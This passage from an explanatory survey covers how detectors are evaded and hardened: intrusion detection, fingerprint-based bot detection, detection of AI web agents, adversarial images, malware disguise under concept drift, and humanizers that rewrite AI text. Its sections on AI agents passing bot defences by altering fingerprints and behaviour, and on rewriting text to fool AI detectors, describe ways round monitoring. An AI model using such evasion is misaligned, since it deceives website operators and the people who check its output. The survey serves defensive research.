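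The researchers tested this with attacks that imitated normal traffic. The detector's performance fell by less than 2 points out of 100 when an attacker with full knowledge of that traffic copied its packet patterns, and by less than 3 when the attacker also copied how users interact with services. In a set of evasion tests that included packet imitation, competing detectors lost more than 66 points of their F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

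Those small losses depend on suitable settings. IDSMorph groups connections by service, comparing their similarity with a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced the F1 score from 99.9 to 96.0, a larger drop than either kind of imitation caused.

Fu and colleagues state that their results apply only to the imitations they implemented. Even their more thorough imitation differed from the several steps of genuine use. An attacker could remove that difference by coordinating the imitation across services, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem. The detector also has nothing to compare with when a service is new or rarely used. Its profile of normal behaviour is less stable for HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that mixes several transfers in one connection.

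The method also assumes that most traffic in a group is harmless. If an attacker made 60 similar connections to a little-used service and genuine users made 40, the attacker's cluster would be the largest and IDSMorph would treat it as normal. Comparison with related services could still expose the attack, unless the attacker dominated those too.

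## Bots that fake browser fingerprints, and when extra cues help

Code in a web page can read the version of a visitor's browser, the screen resolution, the installed fonts, the time zone, the amount of memory and dozens of other attributes. Unlike IDSMorph, the website cannot see what else the visitor's computer does on its network. Together, the attributes form a browser fingerprint, which Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) describe as nearly unique in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Fingerprints are best known as a way to track people, but websites also use them to recognise bots, which are programs that visit pages automatically.

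Thousands of visits from a few machines would normally carry the same few fingerprints, so many bots report false attributes to make one machine look like many phones and laptops. One motive is advertising fraud. Advertisers pay a website's owner for each view of an advertisement, and an owner with too few readers can buy visits from bots. These bots only have to load the page, so a detector has little behaviour to examine and depends more on the fingerprint.

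### Half a million purchased visits

In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well such disguises work. They bought traffic from 20 services that advertised realistic visits, and gave each service its own secret address on a test website. The site recorded only requests to those addresses, so the researchers knew that every recorded visit came from a bot and which service had sent it. Some earlier studies relied on a commercial detector to label visitors as bots or humans, so they could not count the bots that the detector missed.

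Between September and November 2023, the site received 507,080 requests. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, judged each one. Their makers advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%, but on this traffic DataDome had a fool rate of 44.56% and BotD one of 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures, but its tables are consistent.)

The averages hide large differences between the services. DataDome missed 75% of one service's requests, while BotD missed only 10%. Three other services passed BotD every time but passed DataDome at most 21% of the time. A website that blocked every request flagged by either detector would have let through at most 10% of the first service's requests. But two of the smaller services passed each detector more than 80% of the time, so a second detector would have added little against them.

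### Attributes that contradict each other

The researchers then looked for signs that the fingerprints were false. Requests presented as coming from iPhones had 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones had only 12. One service sold visits from Europe, and 99.8% of its requests had internet addresses that matched a European location, but only 56% of them had a time zone that did.

A spatial inconsistency is a conflict between two attributes of the same request, such as an iPhone without touch input. A temporal inconsistency is a change between requests in an attribute that should stay the same. To recognise a returning device, the test site stored a random number in the browser as a cookie. If a browser came back with the same cookie but reported 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 4, one report was probably false.

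Checking every combination of attributes by hand would take too long, so the researchers sorted the attributes into groups, such as those describing the screen or the location, and counted how many different values of one attribute appeared with each value of another. A device that appeared with unusually many screen resolutions ranked at the top. The researchers then picked out impossible combinations, turned them into rules, and applied the rules to the requests that the commercial detectors had accepted.

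| Rules added | DataDome's fool rate | BotD's fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.56% | 52.93% |
| Temporal only | 43.47% | 51.91% |
| Spatial only | 23.96% | 29.67% |
| Both | 23.12% | 29.14% |

Together, the rules reduced evasion by 48.11% for DataDome and 44.95% for BotD. The spatial rules accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The temporal rules depend mostly on a cookie, which the visitor can delete.

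The benefit was uneven. Two services usually passed both detectors. DataDome alone caught 16% of the larger one's requests, and adding the rules raised that to 66%. For the smaller one, which sent only 382 requests, the share rose from 3% to 8%. Venugopalan and colleagues also derived rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the other 20%, and detection fell by less than half a percentage point. But both parts came from the same 20 services, so this result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on a new service that behaves differently.

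### Genuine visitors with inconsistent fingerprints

To measure false alarms, the researchers invited students at their university to visit the site. The rules flagged about 70 of the students' 2,206 requests (3.16%). The researchers suspect some students were experimenting with tools that change how a browser identifies itself. At the same rate, a website with a million human requests a day would have 31,600 false alarms daily.

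Some people alter their fingerprints to avoid tracking. The Brave browser changes the memory size and number of processor cores it reports. The new values are plausible, so they broke no spatial rules. But Brave keeps its cookies, so the changes between visits triggered temporal rules. The rules also flagged every request from the Tor Browser, because its time zone did not match the location of its IP address. DataDome also flagged all of the Tor requests and 41% of those from Brave, while BotD flagged none from either browser.

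Venugopalan and colleagues suggest giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software, instead of blocking them. This does less harm to people flagged by mistake, but it also gives bots another chance to get through. Fayolle and colleagues point out that bots can now solve many traditional CAPTCHAs, and that their operators can pay people to solve the rest.

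### Why pairs of attributes reveal more

Suppose 30% of a website's visitors use iPhones and half of all visitors have touch input. A bot operator knows both figures and, for each bot visit, picks the device and the touch support independently at random in those proportions.

| | Real visitors | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone with touch input | 30% | 15% |
| iPhone without touch input | 0% | 15% |
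| Other device with touch input | 20% | 35% |
| Other device without touch input | 50% | 35% |

In both columns, 30% of visits show an iPhone and 50% show touch input, so a detector that checks one attribute at a time finds nothing wrong. But 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of bot visits show an iPhone without touch input, a combination that never occurs in real visits.

If a detector checks five independent pairs of this kind, a bot passes all five 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so the detector catches 56% of its requests. With ten such pairs, it would catch 80%.

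This result depends heavily on the pairs being independent. Suppose instead that each of the five pairs combines the iPhone with a different feature, one that every iPhone has and half of all visitors have. Each pair still exposes 15% of requests on its own. But a bot can fail these checks only when it claims to be an iPhone, which happens in 30% of visits. In those visits, the probability that it lacks at least one of the five features is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Together, the five pairs expose only 0.3 × 0.97 = 29% of requests, and adding more features of the same kind could never raise this above 30%.

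The calculation also assumes that the bot chooses each attribute separately. A bot that runs in an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer doesn't need to fake any of them, just as FreeWave used Skype itself instead of imitating it.

### AI agents in real browsers

Many AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on websites, work in this way. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), they can use nearly all the routes to a website that people and ordinary bots use. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, with 56 students. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and took part in a forum on a test website, which recorded 418 browser features and 50 features of their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the seven agents and the humans apart.

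| Features used | F1 score on familiar tasks | F1 score on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | no test |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The browser features were the weakest because three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students used their own computers, and the researchers warn that matches between agents and students could well occur in practice.

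Behaviour separated agents from people almost perfectly. The agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, while people's moved continuously. Some agents pasted whole passages, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys. A mismatch between browser fingerprint and behaviour could also reveal an agent. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, yet it pasted text with a keyboard shortcut that Macs do not use.

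Scores on unfamiliar tasks show that it helps to add a cue that distribution shift affects differently. People and agents scroll and type differently in a forum than in a flight-booking form, so a classifier that uses only behaviour loses accuracy when the task changes. The browser's attributes stay the same, and adding them recovered most of the loss. With both kinds of feature, accuracy also levelled off sooner, after about one minute of browsing instead of three. Neither classifier would help much against an advertising bot that loads a page and leaves.

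The researchers also tried the free bot controls of Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security services to many websites. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own classifier, which recognised all seven, but the comparison favours the classifier because they had trained it on those same agents.

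Fayolle and colleagues tested six AI agents on websites with different defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents passed every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from humans, and from one another, without looking at behaviour. They did this by combining the browser fingerprint with details of the network connection and the browser's requests. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. In the other study, for example, the agent Skyvern reported a New York time zone and an invented screen resolution, which set it apart from the agents that left their fingerprints alone. However, Fayolle and colleagues used their own machines to represent genuine visitors, and these are a small sample of the browsers that a real website sees.

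A detector may also miss agents because its training data contained none. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained a neural network to classify visitors as humans or bots, and it misclassified 39.1% of real AI agents as human. When he added agents as a third class, three kinds of model recognised them without error in all 30 training runs, using cues that had also been available to the first detector.

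These agents made little effort to hide. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an agent that tried to hide. Altering only its browser or only its behaviour left it detectable, but altering both got it past every check in the study. The timing between its actions was still a possible cue.

### When the evader can optimise against the detector

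Bot operators usually have to guess what a detector measures, but researchers in image recognition have tested evaders who know what the detector measures. Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them.

To identify altered images, a detector published in 2019 added random noise to each image and measured how the network's raw scores for the possible labels shifted. In an altered image, the noise tended to raise the correct label's score, as if it were partly undoing the alteration. The detector caught 99% of altered images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

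In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) optimised their altered images directly to make those scores resemble the scores of ordinary images. The detector then caught at most 2.2% of the altered images, even at a false-positive rate of 5%. A neural network that examined the same scores for any kind of anomaly caught at most 1.6%.

They also tried retraining the detector. A detector trained on the new images caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after the researchers optimised against it too. After many rounds of evasion and retraining, the detector caught 2.9%. It used 20 numbers for each image, ten scores with noise and ten without. These all came from the output of one network, and the evader could adjust them together. Hosseini and colleagues argue that such a detector relies on a property the network does not need to classify images, so an evader can alter an image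 to imitate that property and still have it misclassified.

Combining several detectors does not help if they are closely related. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied images changed so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, while the network kept giving the original label with full confidence. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell to about 8%. Detectors that relied on the network's confidence caught none of these images. Another detector, which measured how far the network's internal signals were from those of normal images, caught every altered image.

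When Borji also optimised the images against that distance, detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the network still gave the original label almost every time. A detector fitted to different data failed in the same way, so the evader needed to know the kind of detector but not its exact settings.

The effect spread to detectors that Borji had not targeted. One that measured the distance separately for each kind of object fell from 95% to 0%, and one that used an earlier stage of the network fell from 100% to 22%. When he optimised against both stages, all of these detectors fell to 0%, so they did not fail independently. One detector seemed to resist at first, but it flagged 77% of normal images when Borji checked it on fresh ones.

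These experiments gave the evader advantages that a bot operator lacks. An image can be changed by tiny amounts, and an evader who has the detector can calculate how each change will affect the detector's score. A bot operator usually sees only whether the bot gets in, and can't make tiny changes to a trait like device type. Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection, though. Venugopalan and colleagues trained models only on fingerprints and the commercial detectors' verdicts. On requests held back for testing, these models predicted BotD's verdict correctly 97.7% of the time and DataDome's 81.7% of the time. An operator who collected enough verdicts could presumably do the same.

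### Choosing an extra cue

An extra cue is therefore worth adding if it is independent of the cues already in use, so that it catches bots the others miss. It should also be hard to make consistent with all the others, and evaders should be unable to optimise against it directly. Time zone and internet address are only somewhat hard to make consistent. They come from different sources and many operators failed to match them, but a careful operator could. Behaviour adds more, because a convincing browser does not make typing or mouse movements look human. In AI-written text, word probability and style may complement each other in the same way, since language models tuned to evade a probability-based detector were still recognisable by their style.

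Venugopalan and colleagues also consider physical quirks of a device's hardware, which software cannot change and which differ even between two devices of the same model. A bot operator could not give one machine the quirks of a thousand phones. But the researchers acknowledge a threat to privacy, because a website that measured these quirks could recognise a person's device on every visit, even after the person had deleted all cookies.

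## Disguised malware as software changes

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as an app that steals passwords or a document that installs spyware when opened. Many detectors judge a file by its contents, without running it. They learn from thousands of harmless and malicious files, and represent each file as a list of features, such as the functions it calls. An attacker can disguise malware by giving it features of harmless files, but the disguised file still has to do its harm. This restricts the attacker more than someone disguising an advertising bot, which only has to load a page.

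### Malicious PDFs that resemble harmless ones

A PDF file can contain program code, usually JavaScript, which attackers use to take over the computer of whoever opens the file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested several disguises on detectors from earlier research. The test files came from a collection published in 2013, so the results are historical. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, examine how the parts of a file refer to one another. PDFRate examines the file's contents and details such as its size and author.

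All the detectors were nearly perfect on ordinary files, with AUROCs above 0.99. EvadeML is a program that tries many changes to a malicious file and checks that it still does harm. It found a version that evaded SL2013 for 84 of 100 malicious files, and one that evaded Hidost for 98.

One reason is that detectors learn from attackers' carelessness. Whether a PDF names an author can help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones, but an attacker can easily add a name. Conserved features are harder to change because the malware stops working without them. One example is the entry that makes a PDF run its code on opening. Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087 features and seven among Hidost's 961. When they used a standard statistical method to pick a similarly small set of useful features for SL2013, only three of the eight it chose were conserved, because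 a feature can be essential to malware and still be common in harmless files.

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but it was too inaccurate for ordinary use. At a setting that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones.

Detectors of this kind also failed against other disguises. In reverse mimicry, an attacker inserts malicious code into a harmless file. Some of these files passed because the code was in an unusual place that SL2013 and Hidost did not check. Another attack exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software read files, and a detector built on PDFRate's conserved features caught none of the resulting files. In both cases the malware still had its conserved features, but the detector failed to record them.

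Conserved features were more useful as a constraint on retraining. Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors on disguised malware, using either real files from EvadeML or simulated disguises made by changing the list of features directly. A simulation can produce impossible malware, such as a malicious PDF with no code to run, so they also ran simulations that kept the conserved features unchanged. The table shows how often EvadeML failed to get a file past each detector.

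| Retraining | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Real files from EvadeML | 96% | 98% |
| Simulated disguises | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated disguises with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files did well against EvadeML but poorly against other attacks. Most of them caught none of the malware disguised by MalGAN, a program that adds features of harmless files to malware, while detectors retrained with conserved features fixed caught all of it. Another attack made malicious files resemble the harmless files that PDFRate rated as safest. It usually got past a version of PDFRate retrained on EvadeML's files, but versions retrained on simulated disguises withstood it.

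The constrained retraining helped even when an attack hid the conserved features. The retrained detector caught 98% of files from the attack that exploited the flaw in how PDFRate reads PDFs, presumably because it also used PDFRate's other 131 features.

### Why a detector becomes outdated

In the PDF tests, the training and test files came from the same collection. A detector in use faces concept drift, because developers keep adding functions to harmless programs and malware authors keep changing theirs, partly to avoid detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports that in a typical month of 2024, 27% to 50% of Windows malware families (groups of related programs) had not appeared in the previous month's data.

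Suppose a detector flags every app that uses a certain function, and 100 of every 1,000 apps are malware. Two years after the detector was trained, many malware authors have switched to a newer function, and more harmless apps now use the old one.

| | Training year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
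| Share of alarms that are correct | 64% | 18% |
| F1 score | 71 | 23 |

The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of malware caught. Here it falls from 71 to 23 even though nobody has disguised anything to fool this particular detector.

Real detectors use thousands of features, but their performance can decline just as steeply. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of Android malware detector on apps from Google Play. Their dataset contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. Detectors that were never updated had an average F1 score of 80.4 in the first month of testing and 26.7 over the whole test period.

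Concept drift also makes disguises more effective. McFadden and colleagues disguised malware that all seven detectors recognised in its original form. The disguises worked on 70.0% of malware from the detectors' training year, 78.7% from the following year and 95.4% from three years after training. An old detector may still recognise a malicious app, but a smaller change is probably enough to hide it.

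### How REPLICANT disguises malware

REPLICANT is a program that learns to disguise malware by adding code from harmless apps. It removes nothing, so the malware keeps its conserved features. The disguise can still work because most detectors weigh all features together. If the malicious code adds 3 points to a suspicion score and each harmless addition subtracts half a point, seven additions bring the score below zero.

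REPLICANT learns by trial and error on a substitute detector. It then has 20 attempts per app to get past the real one, receiving only a pass or fail result each time. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and real detector, many of which differed in design, features or training year. On average, REPLICANT succeeded with 78.8% of the malware, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier Android attack. Choosing the additions at random succeeded with 59.4%. The attack's success therefore comes more from how easily harmless code sways these detectors than from what REPLICANT has learned.

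### Active learning and adversarial training

A defender can respond to concept drift with active learning. Experts label a limited number of new files each month, usually the ones the detector is least certain about, and the defender uses them to update the detector. McFadden and colleagues allowed 400 labels a month. Adversarial training instead targets disguised malware by retraining the detector on it. In each of several rounds, the defender attacks the detector and adds the disguised files that evade it to the training data, labeled as malware.

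The researchers compared these methods over a test period of up to three years. They measured ordinary performance as the area under a curve of monthly F1 scores, divided by the length of the period. For example, if the scores in three successive months are 80, 40 and 20, the curve averages 60 between the first two months and 30 between the last two, which gives 45. The table averages this measure over detectors trained on apps from 2021 and from 2022, and reports attack success over time in the same way.

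| Updates to the detector | F1 over time | Attack success with full access | Attack success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new disguises every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly reduced attack success. The experts' labels taught the detector about new software, but none of the new examples were disguised. Adversarial training nearly eliminated successful attacks but added less than 3 points to the F1 score over time, and it lowered the score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

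The simplest combination of the methods, adversarial training once followed by active learning every month, let about 20% of attacks succeed. The monthly updates improved performance on new apps but undid some of the protection against disguises. In the last row, the defender also disguised the malware found each month and trained the detector on those examples. This kept attack success below 1% with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

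Detectors with these low attack success rates can still miss much of the malware, because attack success, unlike the fool rate, counts only malware that the detectors catch when it is not disguised. Suppose 1,000 malicious apps arrive, and a detector recognises 300 of them in their original form. If attack success is 1%, disguise hides 3 of those 300, but the other 700 pass undisguised. Even the best F1 score over time, 49.8, is far below the 80.4 of a newly trained detector.

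The attacks in this comparison also stayed the same throughout the test period, while the detectors changed. When REPLICANT could learn from the adversarially trained detectors themselves, its success rate rose from 0.1% to 9.9%. It succeeded 62.4% of the time against detectors trained against an older attack. McFadden and colleagues say this is because the older attack tends to repeat a small number of changes, so the detectors learn to recognise only those.

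Adversarial training also protects poorly against added code the defender has not seen. In another test, the researchers trained detectors on disguises made from half of their collection of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the whole collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. The researchers did not test whether monthly retraining would keep up with an attacker who kept finding new code to add.

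### Protection against one attack at a time

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in AdvDA, a Windows malware detector built to cope with concept drift. It converts a program into an image and learns to represent old and new software in similar ways. Each month, the researchers updated it with 500 labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware.

The researchers used two attacks, neither of which specifically imitates harmless software. PGD makes small changes to a program's image, with full knowledge of the detector. It got past the unprotected detector every time, but the changed image doesn't have to correspond to a working program. MalGuise modifies real programs and sees only the detector's score. It succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with over 90% against an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes. The researchers think AdvDA resists MalGuise because its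 image network largely ignores small local changes.

Training AdvDA on PGD's changes reduced PGD's success rate to 3.2%, but MalGuise still succeeded 13.8% of the time. Training it on programs modified by MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success rate to 5.1%, but PGD still succeeded every time. Against the version trained on PGD's changes, PGD's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9% when it could make changes four times as large as those in training.

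Adding older malware disguised by MalGuise to the training data lowered MalGuise's success rate further, to 3.2%, but the detector then caught only 31.3% of undisguised malware, down from about 70%. Training also took 18.4 hours a month instead of less than one.

Li and colleagues suggest running several detectors, each trained against a different attack, and flagging a file if any of them flags it. They have not tested this, and it could increase false alarms. If two detectors each flagged a different 1% of harmless files, the combination would flag 2%.

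### Drift alarms as a second cue

Alongside a malware detector, some defenders run a separate program that flags files unlike the training data for experts to check. It is meant to find new kinds of software, but it might also flag a disguised file that the detector has accepted. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this on Windows and Android software data. In most of its tests, experts checked the 500 most unusual files from a month, which was 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files. An attack succeeded only if the detector accepted the file and the file's drift score, which measures how unusual it is, kept it out of those 500.

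The researchers tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. Suppose a neural network places every file on a line, with harmless files clustered around 10, malware around −10, and the boundary between them at 0. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each group and compares this with the usual distance. Transcendent, as they used it, measures the distance from the boundary. If a disguise moves a malicious file to 25, CADE flags it as unusual because it is 15 away from the nearest centre. Transcendent treats it as a particularly clear case of a harmless file because it is so far from the boundary. If the disguise moves the file to 10, neither detector flags it.

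Against the Windows malware detector alone, the attack's success rate rose from about 78% to 100% as the researchers allowed larger changes. When they added CADE, a drift detector, overall success began to fall once the changes were large, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. CADE therefore provided a second signal, but mainly against heavily altered files. On the Android data, success fell at first and then rose again when the attacker had more features to choose from.

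Transcendent was easier to fool. Large changes designed to fool the malware detector often fooled Transcendent too, because they moved files further from the decision boundary. Attacks on the Windows data succeeded most often when Transcendent used an internal representation from the same kind of network as the malware detector. A drift alarm adds little protection when it relies on much the same information as the detector, just as extra browser attributes add little protection against bots when they all fail together.

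The attacker in these tests knew only 10% of the training data and had to practise on substitute models. But the researchers changed lists of features rather than the malware itself. On the Android data, they assumed that an attacker could add any feature without breaking the app, so real Android malware may be harder to disguise.

Drift alarms also give attackers an opportunity if the defender trains on the flagged files. An attacker can submit harmless but unusual files that share a feature with the malware, so that the detector learns to associate that feature with harmless software. Yang and colleagues assumed that every new training file came from the attacker. Planting 4,000 files raised the success rate of a small disguise against the Android malware detector from 72% to 88%. But planting more files could reduce success against the detector combined with CADE, because CADE's network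 had to tell the planted files apart and moved them away from the centre of the harmless files.

### Alarms that monitor whole groups of files

Other drift alarms compare groups of files instead of judging each file separately. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the malware detector's scores into ranges and compares how many fall into each:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (c_b - r_b)\,\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

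Here r_b is the share of earlier scores in range b, and c_b is the share of current scores in that range. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a negligible shift and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tried to fool a Windows malware detector without causing such a shift. Their attacker had full access to the detector and changed features directly, so the disguises may not correspond to working programs. With very small changes, about 3% of the malware passed and the PSI was close to zero. The researchers counted every malicious file that passed, so some of that 3% may be malware the detector would have missed anyway.

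Larger changes let 72% of the malware pass but raised the PSI to 0.51. The researchers then penalised changes that made the malware less like the original. One penalty kept the PSI below 0.1, but less than 4% of the malware passed. Another let 95% pass with a PSI of 0.33, which is still a large shift. No attack combined a high success rate with a low PSI, but one let 17% of the malware pass with a PSI of 0.22, which an alarm set at 0.25 would have missed.

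The test also favoured the defender, because it compared a whole set of malware before and after the disguise. Suppose a detector normally scores 10% of malware as harmless, and disguising every file raises this to 30%. With two score ranges, harmless and malicious, the PSI is 0.27. If only one malicious file in 50 is disguised, the share rises from 10% to just 10.4%, and the PSI is about 0.0002. An alarm based on the PSI could reveal a disguise that many attackers use at once, but not a rare one.

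## Rewriting AI text to sound human

A humanizer is a tool or model that rewrites AI text to make it sound human. Disguised malware has to keep working, which limits what an attacker can change, but rewritten text doesn't have to pass a comparable test. If a humanizer changes a date or garbles a sentence, the person who hands in the text may not notice. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reports that sellers of humanizers mainly target students, and that some target marketers who publish hundreds of AI-written blog posts.

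A humanizer has to get past a detector and often convince a human reader too. A rewrite can convince the reader even as its detector statistic moves further from human writing.

### Why fluent text can be easier to detect

An early study, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), compared methods of decoding, the step in which software uses a language model's probabilities to pick the next word. Improvements in decoding had made generated text better at fooling people, but had also introduced statistical abnormalities that made the text easy for software to detect. Even expert raters could mistake machine-made passages of several sentences for human writing more than 30% of the time.

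The simplest method of generating text picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Sometimes it picks a very improbable word, which may make no sense in context, and a reader notices. Other methods prevent this by ignoring words below some cut-off. The text reads better, but it lacks the unusual words that people use.

If the words below the cut-off make up 5% of human writing, a 200-word human text contains about ten of them, while a text generated with the cut-off contains none. A reader would hardly notice the absence of ten unusual words, but a program can count them. If each word is independent of the others, only about one such human text in 28,500 would contain none (0.95²⁰⁰), so a count of zero is strong evidence that the text was generated.

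*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work that people mostly look for errors of meaning, while trained classifiers rely more on statistical artefacts. It also cites a finding that people without tools identified machine-generated text with only 54% accuracy. These results concern much older language models, and whether the same gap exists for current rewriting tools depends on the tool and the detector.

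### Light and heavy rewriting

Baidya and colleagues had a small language model rewrite 200 machine-generated answers from each of their two collections in two stages, light and heavy. The light rewriting made the tone more informal and varied the sentence lengths. The heavy rewriting started from the light version, removed more of the typical marks of AI writing, and added conversational imperfections. The researchers scored every version with five supervised detectors, which gave ten comparisons.

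Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten cases. The exception was DistilBERT on the first collection, where it fell. BERT's AUROC on the second collection, for example, rose from 0.953 to 0.995. The researchers think the rewriting model added its own patterns to those already in the text, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons. The table shows the share of machine-generated answers that each detector flagged in the first collection.

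| Detector | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting | Average score of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0.08 |
| ELECTRA | 100% | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| DistilBERT | 99.5% | 89.5% | 67.5% | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0.23 |

The last column matters because a detector that gives human texts high scores will flag many of them as AI-written. ELECTRA caught 89% of the heavily rewritten answers, but it probably also flagged a large share of the human ones.

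The average scores reported by Baidya and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT scored most of the heavily rewritten texts it missed near 0, although they conclude that heavy rewriting moved texts into the uncertain region around the threshold of 0.5. If DistilBERT had scored the 67.5% it caught near 1 and the 32.5% it missed near 0.5, the average would have been about 0.84, but it was 0.66. A slightly lower threshold would therefore have caught few of the missed texts.

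The benchmark measured only detection. No readers judged which version sounded more human, and a stronger rewriting model might have produced different results.

### How far a rewrite moves and where it lands

A humanizer can change a text a great deal without making it resemble human writing. Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, measured this with pairs of passages, each consisting of a human original and an AI version of it. Paneru trained language models to turn the AI version back into the human one, then compared their output with the human passages on 11 markers, such as word length and the number of commas. For each marker, a shift score measures the movement:

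$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{rewrite} - \text{AI version}}{\text{human} - \text{AI version}}$$

A score of 0 means no change, 1 means that the rewrites match the human average, and 2 means that they overshot it by the size of the original gap. A negative score means that they moved away from the human average. For example, the AI versions averaged 3.38 commas and the human passages 2.66, so rewrites averaging 3.02 would score 0.5. Paneru capped the scores at −1 and 2.

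| Average per passage | AI version | Mistral-7B's rewrite | BART-large's rewrite | Human original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 41.8 | 77.9 | 46.3 | 50.8 |
| Letters per word | 5.84 | 5.16 | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Commas | 3.38 | 4.43 | 2.58 | 2.66 |

Mistral-7B, the larger model, had a higher average shift than BART-large (1.279 compared with 0.829). But it hit the cap of 2 on five markers, and it added commas when it should have removed them. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. A model that scored 2 on half the markers and 0 on the other half would average 1 without matching human writing on any of them.

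Paneru therefore recommends also reporting the absolute distance from the human value, but does not give this figure. The average distance, calculated from the shift scores, was 0.73 of the original gap for Mistral-7B and 0.29 for BART-large. The true figure for Mistral-7B is higher because the caps exclude part of its error.

Mistral-7B's rewrites also had a perplexity of 9.03 under GPT-2, compared with 23.69 for the human passages and 27.15 for BART-large's rewrites. They were far more predictable than human writing, so a perplexity detector would probably have flagged them, even though their contractions and extra questions may have made them look casual to a reader.

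This remains a guess, because Paneru didn't test the rewrites on detectors or readers. Part of the gap was also artificial, because the models that wrote the AI versions were told to be formal and avoid contractions. Their complete lack of contractions is therefore weak evidence of how AI normally writes. And BART-large's near-perfect averages don't guarantee that its texts vary as human texts do. FreeWave's calls, for example, had the right average packet length but varied too little.

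### One cue gives way to another

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tracks how individual cues changed as the researchers made AI text harder to detect. Nine language models wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each imitating a particular user. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

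When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The researchers then tried to improve the imitation, for instance with samples of the user's writing. They also generated 20 candidates for each reply and kept the one that another classifier rated most human. After these changes, detection accuracy was still 70–80%.

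The most useful cues for detecting AI text changed after optimisation. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were at first among the strongest signs, but average word length then became the most useful cue on all three platforms. Few readers would notice that a person's words had become slightly longer on average, whereas hashtags and emojis are easy to see.

The researchers measured each cue's contribution relative to the others. If emojis no longer reveal that a model wrote the text, word length will account for a larger share of the classifier's decisions even if it has not changed. A larger share therefore does not prove that optimisation made word length less human.

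The 70–80% figure is also hard to apply to a detector in use. Pagan and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of AI reply, which a detector facing unknown tools could not do. But a single sentence gives any detector little evidence. A detector that was 75% accurate on both human and AI text would wrongly flag one in four genuine users.

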